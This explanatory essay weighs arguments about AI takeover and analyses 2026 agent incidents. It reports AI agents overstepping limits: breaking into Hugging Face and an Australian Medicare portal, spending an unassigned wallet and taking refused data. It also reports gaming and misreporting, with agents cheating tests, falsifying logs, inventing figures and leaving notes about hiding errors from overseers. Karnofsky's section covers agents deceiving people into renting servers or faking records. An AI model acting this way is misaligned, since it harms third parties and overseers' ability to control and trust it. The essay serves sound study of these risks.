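One careless company wouldn't normally lead to a takeover, since most companies don't have much power for an AI to take. The leading AI developers matter far more. If five of them each have a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is about 59%. These figures are invented, but they show that incentives for oversight have to work on nearly all of these developers, including the ones that compete hardest.

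### Clever individuals and organized societies

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has a different reason to doubt that ability brings power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she disputes the argument from human dominance over other species, which Carlsmith also finds weak.

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. Most of Bob's advantages came from the intelligence of millions of other people, who shared and stored what they learned. A machine as smart as one human, with no access to any of this, would be about as powerful as Alice.

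Modern geniuses have access to modern technology, and they still live much like everyone else. A machine twice as smart as any person could buy a somewhat larger share of the technology everybody else uses, but it wouldn't get technology twice as good. About 100,000 people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The mathematician John von Neumann was one of them, and Grace notes that his joining did not make the work quick.

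Clever people don't generally end up in charge. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, a club for people with high IQs, isn't very powerful. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and AI systems may have none of them. An AI can't usually own property, and any money it earns goes to its owner. People also have good reason to distrust machines whose aims they can't check, so they may prefer a slightly less capable person for a sensitive job.

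Grace adds that an AI system's opponents will have AI too. An AI that makes pictures by itself would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but by late 2022 the artist could also use AI. Brilliant AI prosecutors would likewise face brilliant AI defense lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) offers a related view of institutions and denies that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy."

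Grace's comparison between human geniuses and their neighbors is informative, but human geniuses can't be copied, and we can learn little from them about a system that can work on a problem for thousands of hours in a week. Grace's point about tools is better, though it assumes that people's AI systems are on their side. If a defense lawyer's AI and a prosecutor's AI had the same hidden aims, they could work together against both lawyers. Systems from different developers may well have different aims, but copies of one model presumably wouldn't.

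Grace grants much of this. She guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating, the two things she credits for human success. She also thinks the outcome probably depends on the total amount of thinking machines do and how much of it is aimed at taking power. A group of systems slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but one as capable as a million human civilizations probably could.

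She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think disaster was overwhelmingly likely. Her arguments work best against a sudden takeover by a few moderately superhuman machines, and in her own scenarios machines sometimes gain power in the long run.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that machines no smarter than people could defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. He sets aside the question of why they would want to and supposes that they all work together against us.

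His estimate starts with a single AI system, built around 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that developing such a system takes vastly more computing power than running it. Once training is over, the developer can use the same computers to run copies. If training takes an amount *T* of computing and one copy uses *R* in a year, the number of copies the developer could run for a year is

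*N* = *T* / *R*.

With the report's figures, *N* comes to several hundred million. Karnofsky estimates that this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces and their reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on the same hardware, so there might soon be billions.

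The result depends heavily on *R*. Many recent models use a lot of computing to reason before they answer. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, the developer could run only several million copies. That would still be a very large workforce, but it would be far smaller than the world's and would take much longer to become a rival civilization.

Karnofsky's argument also depends on the system being quite general. A hundred million copies of a program that could only write code would be much less worrying than the same number of copies of a system that could do any remote job. The latter would count as AGI under many definitions, so Karnofsky shows how a takeover might happen without superintelligence, but not without broad human-like ability.

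A skeptic can also object that many copies of an AI system have capability but not power. Copies on a company's servers can do only what the company permits, and the company can turn them off. Karnofsky replies that people will give them access because it is profitable. He expects companies to use AI throughout the economy, including for major decisions and perhaps to operate robots and weapons. In his scenario, most of the systems would behave well until they had a chance to act together, much as rebels avoid hopeless attacks on a government.

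AI systems would need some computers of their own to avoid being shut down. Karnofsky suggests that they might use promises, threats or deception to get people to rent servers for them, or fake their records so that a company thought its machines were working normally. If people created only a few AI systems, he thinks the situation might be even more dangerous in many ways, because one that escaped could copy itself and face little competition for server space.

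He compares this to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. The comparison makes it harder to dismiss machines as harmless because they lack bodies. But we couldn't switch off the power on another planet, whereas the machines would start out on ours, using electricity we supply. The comparison therefore leaves out the main advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor think we have.

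Karnofsky and Grace agree more than they seem to, since both think the total amount of thinking AI systems do matters more than how clever any one system is. They disagree about what goals the systems would have. Grace expects only a small part of that thinking to go toward seizing power at first, while Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that nearly all of it eventually would.

### How much do people let agents do?

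Companies have a strong reason to hand over control because supervision is slow and costs money. If one company checks everything its agents do and its rival checks only a tenth of it, the rival may well finish first. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (October 2026), Unger and Narayanan wrote that Silicon Valley's dominant program for AI is almost entirely about automating human labor. They blamed this partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science. They would prefer AI that helps people do their jobs. But if most of the industry wants to remove people from the work, it will also remove many of those who might notice something going wrong.

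*Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. The executives would still have the formal authority to reject the AI's advice. That authority could be hard to use, though, because after years of good advice they might have lost the habit, and perhaps the knowledge, needed to tell when to reject it.

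Agents already work with much less supervision than they did in 2025. That year Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the best general-purpose agents could handle only tasks where errors did little harm, and that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen agents working together had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticized the announcement in their newsletter. The "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and Google hadn't said whether people had to restart or approve anything, or whether the agents had copied existing code. In an earlier run the agents had apparently cheated. The reviewers still accepted mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

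Software was always likely to adopt AI first, because programmers can test code and throw away what doesn't work. Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers that their own field has had to work out how to adapt before law or journalism. The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes is therefore a useful sign of how quickly one industry can change, but it is a poor measure of the AI's power. An AI gains very little power by writing code that a person reads before using. An agent that can run its own code on the company's computers without asking has much more power, even if it writes only a few lines.

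An AI system may gain power only well after it has the ability to use it, but people also sometimes grant authority before a system is good at the job. Wiblin's AI managers, for example, were running a café and a shop while still bad at much of the work, though those were small experiments.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

In September 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had acted outside their developers' control, Kapoor and Narayanan published a reassessment, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. They also write that they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could improve in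 fields such as cybersecurity.

The admission about testing weakens their original argument the most. They had held that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which is slow and gives society many chances to intervene. If an agent can break out of a test, it can do so before society has had any of those chances. At that stage no customer has bought the product and no regulator has looked at it, so only the developer's own precautions can stop the agent.

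Kapoor and Narayanan's admission about cybersecurity matters nearly as much, because hacking is one of the few abilities an AI system can use to gain access nobody gave it. They now call cyberoffense an urgent risk and say its unique properties let agents carry it out autonomously. They don't conclude that the same will be true of other dangerous abilities, and they want defenses against each specific risk.

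They have also become much less confident about "AI control", by which they mean security measures that keep agents within limits whether or not the agents are aligned. In September 2025 they wrote that achieving it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later they said that it was not a solved problem, but that they were cautiously optimistic it could keep pace with AI's capabilities given enough investment. They still think extra money would do more good in control than in alignment.

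They stand by their claim that change will be continuous, and the year's events give it some support. When the agents' misbehavior became public, the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce, and known methods of control would have prevented the most prominent case. This is roughly what we would expect if there is no single point at which control is lost. But we can learn only from misbehavior we detect, and more capable agents should be better at hiding it.

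In November, Kapoor and Narayanan launched a research organization with Rishi Bommasani. Its topics include the prospects for AI self-improvement and the obstacles between AI's capabilities and its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed at which people and organizations change to limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities do.

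Narayanan and Kapoor had always advised keeping machines from gaining power they don't need, and predicted that companies would mostly follow this advice. The advice is sound whichever side is right about takeover, but the prediction looks weaker than it did in 2025. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies are run, to end the habit of moving fast and breaking things.

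## Would such a system try to take control, and what do the agent incidents of 2026 show?

Nobody knows whether such a system would try to take control. In 2026 AI agents repeatedly broke rules, and sometimes broke into other people's computers, because doing so helped them with a task. These incidents are a good reason to worry about how agents behave, but nobody has shown that any of these agents wanted power for its own sake.

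LeCun has argued for years that machines won't want to dominate us. This objection, like the one that ability doesn't automatically bring power, would still apply if machines had all the listed abilities.

### Intelligence and the urge to dominate

In the 2019 Scientific American article "Don't Fear the Terminator", LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence doesn't produce that drive "any more than horns do."

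The standard reply, called instrumental convergence, is that a capable planner might seek power as a means to whatever goal it has, even if it has no urge to dominate. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any task, and a machine that has been switched off can't finish anything. People with very different ambitions all want money for much the same reason. Geoffrey Hinton gave a version of this argument in September 2026, warning that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

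The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the public argument that the article started among researchers. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot any hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

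LeCun had five answers:

1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to stay on, so you can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
3. Developers would have a way to correct the goal when bad behavior appeared, as education and laws do for people.
4. Physics limits every machine, and a large one with many needs is easy to attack.
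5. A second machine built only to stop the first would always win, given similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists.

Zador added that killing people is a risky plan for a robot that isn't all-powerful, since humans might retaliate. An all-powerful robot, he said, would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that we are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

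A little arithmetic shows where they disagree. Let *q* be the chance that the human switches the robot off before it gets the coffee. If the robot presses the button, it avoids that risk but takes on another, a chance *r* that other people stop it in response. Its designers may also subtract a penalty *c* for harming someone. If the coffee is worth one point, leaving the human alone earns 1 − *q* on average and pressing the button earns 1 − *r* − *c*. The robot does better by pressing it if

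*q* > *r* + *c*.

Russell's example sets *r* and *c* to zero, so even a tiny risk of a shutdown is enough to make the robot protect itself. Zador thought *r* would be large, and LeCun thought designers would make *c* large. But the robot could protect itself in many other ways, such as hiding or disabling its off switch, and its designers would need a big enough penalty for each one. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many caveats to add them all explicitly.

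The same arithmetic also supports the skeptics' argument. An attempt to take over the world would provoke enormous resistance, so most machines with ordinary tasks would have good reason not to try. Thorstad raises a similar objection, which Carlsmith partly accepts.

LeCun compared the worry to a fear of cars without brakes, and asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He pointed out that Facebook, his employer at the time, had stopped maximizing clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, because capable people had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of users. Both were right, since the company could correct the goal, but only after it had run the system with the wrong one.

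Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, thought the dispute came down to whether people can fix a machine's values when they differ from ours. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not.

LeCun's view has changed little since. In 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In Seoul this October, 박 reports, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with suitable safety standards, building AI is safer than building jets.

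### What a list of abilities leaves open

A list of abilities describes what a system can do but not what it would choose to do. Two systems could have identical scores for hacking, planning and political strategy, yet when a website refused them access, one might stop and ask while the other looked for a way in. The term "AGI" doesn't describe what a system would choose either, so changing the terminology helps neither side here. This is why Carlsmith's argument has separate premises about power-seeking.

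Persistence is harder to classify. It looks like an ability, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle isn't very useful, and companies train their agents to keep going. But how far an agent will go before it stops also depends on its inclinations. A company that trains an agent to finish longer tasks might therefore unintentionally make it more likely to overstep its instructions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

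That seems to be part of what happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to write a program that exploits a known flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately in an environment isolated from the internet. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers, played a smaller part.

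Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. In the terms of the coffee robot example, *q* was about one. An agent that followed the rules had almost no chance of passing, so nearly any chance of cheating successfully was an improvement.

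Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, took passwords and other credentials, read some private data and copied four private collections of code. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other companies.

OpenAI let three outside investigators, including Ajeya Cotra, examine the agents' behavior. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for a few hours joined in. One agent handed out around a tenth of the assignments.

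The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. They sought Hugging Face's data to find out how this check worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

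The harm was real but limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, and its staff worked around the clock on the response. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. According to The Record, Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but that remark was about the company, not about what the agents were trying to do.

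OpenAI was slow to notice. On June 27 its security staff traced suspicious activity to the same test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July they found that agents had taken over an internal system. The staff made some repairs and restarted the testing two days later. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't realize that its own agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the attack had ended.

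### The Medicare portal and the other cases

In June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task had already broken into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files there.

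The Australian government revealed the breach in September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized OpenAI's response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays and worry in Canberra.

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. The cases date from January to October 6, mostly from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI often didn't discover or disclose them until months later. An earlier article, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), covers the first six cases released under the company's new reporting rules. The table shows examples from both articles.

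| What the agent was working on | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A research task | Took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access | An unauthorized copy of the data |
| A task during testing | Spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers hadn't given it | An unauthorized payment |
| Looking up public data | Entered an organization's internal systems | Changes to live systems |
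| A question about earnings in a California county | Used credentials without permission, failed to find the figures and invented some | A false answer |
| Grading another model's work | Tried to submit fraudulent reports | False findings about a test |

In the hospital and cryptocurrency cases, the models' written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical or permitted, but they took the action anyway. The model with the wallet reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". So ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these cases.

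One case comes closer than the others to evidence about motive. While OpenAI was training a version of its Astra model, the model left notes for its future self saying that it did not answer to corporations or governments and had "no obligation to be subservient". The model did this 27 times. An OpenAI researcher called it relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern.

The notes are unsettling, but they read like the role-playing prompts people have long pasted into chatbots to make them ignore their rules, and a model trained on internet text would have seen many of those. I would take the notes much more seriously if the model had acted on them in its later work. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents also left many notes about hiding mistakes or misbehavior from their overseers. Those worry me more as signs of ordinary dishonesty than of ambition, but dishonest agents are harder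 to supervise whatever their goals.

OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and its reporting framework is voluntary. We can't tell from nineteen cases how common such behavior is, at OpenAI or anywhere else.

### Did the agents do as people asked?

LeCun is not worried by any of this. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his October 1 interview with Fortune. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents "are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

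Michael I. Jordan gave Cerf a similar explanation. He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. In his view, OpenAI ran "rather stupid experiments", let the agents act freely and encouraged them. He thinks it is science fiction to conclude that the agents are self-aware and looking for a way to destroy us.

OpenAI's own findings support much of this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the attack. The agents in the Hugging Face case also lacked the protections that OpenAI gives its products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into systems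 sometimes fell more than a hundredfold.

Bengio explains the cause much as Jordan does, but he is far more worried about what it means for the future. In a September essay that Forlini quotes, he says there is reason to believe that training rewarded successful cheating. If a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the model anyway, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

LeCun is wrong that the agents did exactly as asked. OpenAI asked them to hack a practice target using a particular flaw, and nobody asked them to attack another company. METR found that the agents recognized the attack as outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One could say they were pursuing the score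 OpenAI had trained them to pursue, but if that counts as "what they've been asked to do", the phrase no longer describes what anyone at OpenAI wanted.

His blaming the companies is also hard to reconcile with what he said in 2019. He said then that people clever enough to build very powerful machines wouldn't be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. He now says that some of the leading companies did a terrible job of containing much weaker machines. OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards, though for a sensible reason. If the companies could have prevented the incidents and failed to, that is some reason to rely less on their competence.

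People who worry about takeover emphasize that the behavior was unintended and persistent, and that it is alarming whether or not these systems are called "general". The agents sought internet access, passwords and administrator rights. No one had told them to, but these things were useful for passing a test. This is what the standard reply predicts, on a small scale. In 2019 LeCun argued that such subgoals are much weaker drives than the ones designers build in. In July they were strong enough that hundreds of agents acted on them while recognizing that they shouldn't.

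### Skill, persistence and oversight

The incidents are good evidence that several abilities from the lists already occur together. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents found previously unknown security flaws, tried to falsify the records of their own actions, reasoned about how their test would be scored, and continued for days. These behaviors roughly match cyber-offense, deception, situational awareness and long-horizon planning, four of the nine abilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues. At least a fifth of the agents METR examined showed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% of the records contained small successful falsifications. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI.

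The agents were also bad at much of this. They misjudged the scoring program, quarreled over shared equipment and sometimes crashed their own runs. In the period METR studied, they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. But hundreds of agents working together reached some milestones that METR doubts a single agent of similar ability could have reached.

The evidence about oversight is mixed but mostly bad. Automated graders in the hospital case marked some of the misbehaving agent's answers as correct, and in October a grader itself misbehaved. This is evidence against LeCun's hope that a second machine would reliably stop the first. But Hugging Face first spotted the attack with the help of AI and then used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI also found that a reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous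 actions it tested.

None of this was a loss of control in the strong sense used by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which control is impossible or extremely difficult to regain. The agents acted outside anyone's control for days, but by July 25 OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model that led the attack. Being able to break into one company's servers is also very far from being able to disempower humanity, which would mean holding out against governments, armies and the people who run the power supply.

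The agents also did not show a lasting aim to gain power. They sought access because it might help with a test, and most of their activity faded when their runs ended. This fits fairly well with LeCun's first answer to Russell, that a robot no longer cares about its off switch once it has delivered the coffee. But a company that runs thousands of agents always has some in the middle of a task, and the access one agent gains can remain after its run ends. On July 19 a different OpenAI model, working on a separate test, found what earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

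### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Both readings fit the events of July, because bad engineering can produce unintended behavior and fail to contain it. They lead to different predictions about what will happen when the engineering improves.

| What to observe | If bad engineering is the main problem | If the deeper worry is right |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with clear limits and well-designed rewards | Misbehavior becomes very rare and stays rare | It returns in new forms as agents improve |
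| Access that an agent doesn't need | The agent ignores it | The agent acquires it anyway |
| The end of a task | The agent gives up its access | The agent keeps its access or hides it |
| A planned shutdown | The agent accepts it, even in the middle of a task | The agent resists, even at a cost to its score |

The hundredfold improvement that OpenAI reports is evidence for LeCun and Jordan on the first row, but how reassuring it is depends on how many agents are running. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents in July, the 700 attackers would have been 3.5% of them. A hundredfold reduction would leave 0.035%, or 350 agents in every million. The figure might be much lower, because most of the attackers joined an attack that others had started, and if fewer agents had been prone to start one, there might have been no attack.

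Resistance to a shutdown in the middle of a task would support Russell's argument, but it wouldn't by itself show that the agent had a lasting aim. Evidence of a lasting aim would require the same agent to seek or protect power across unrelated tasks, including ones where power didn't help. Researchers would also need to check that the agent wasn't acting out a story or following a hint in its instructions. A few well-controlled results of this kind would persuade me more than another 19 incidents.

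METR's investigation didn't cover the questions that would help most: whether the July attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training. The investigators couldn't run new experiments on the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. OpenAI has since put the model in restricted storage, which is sensible security but makes the most relevant experiments harder to do.
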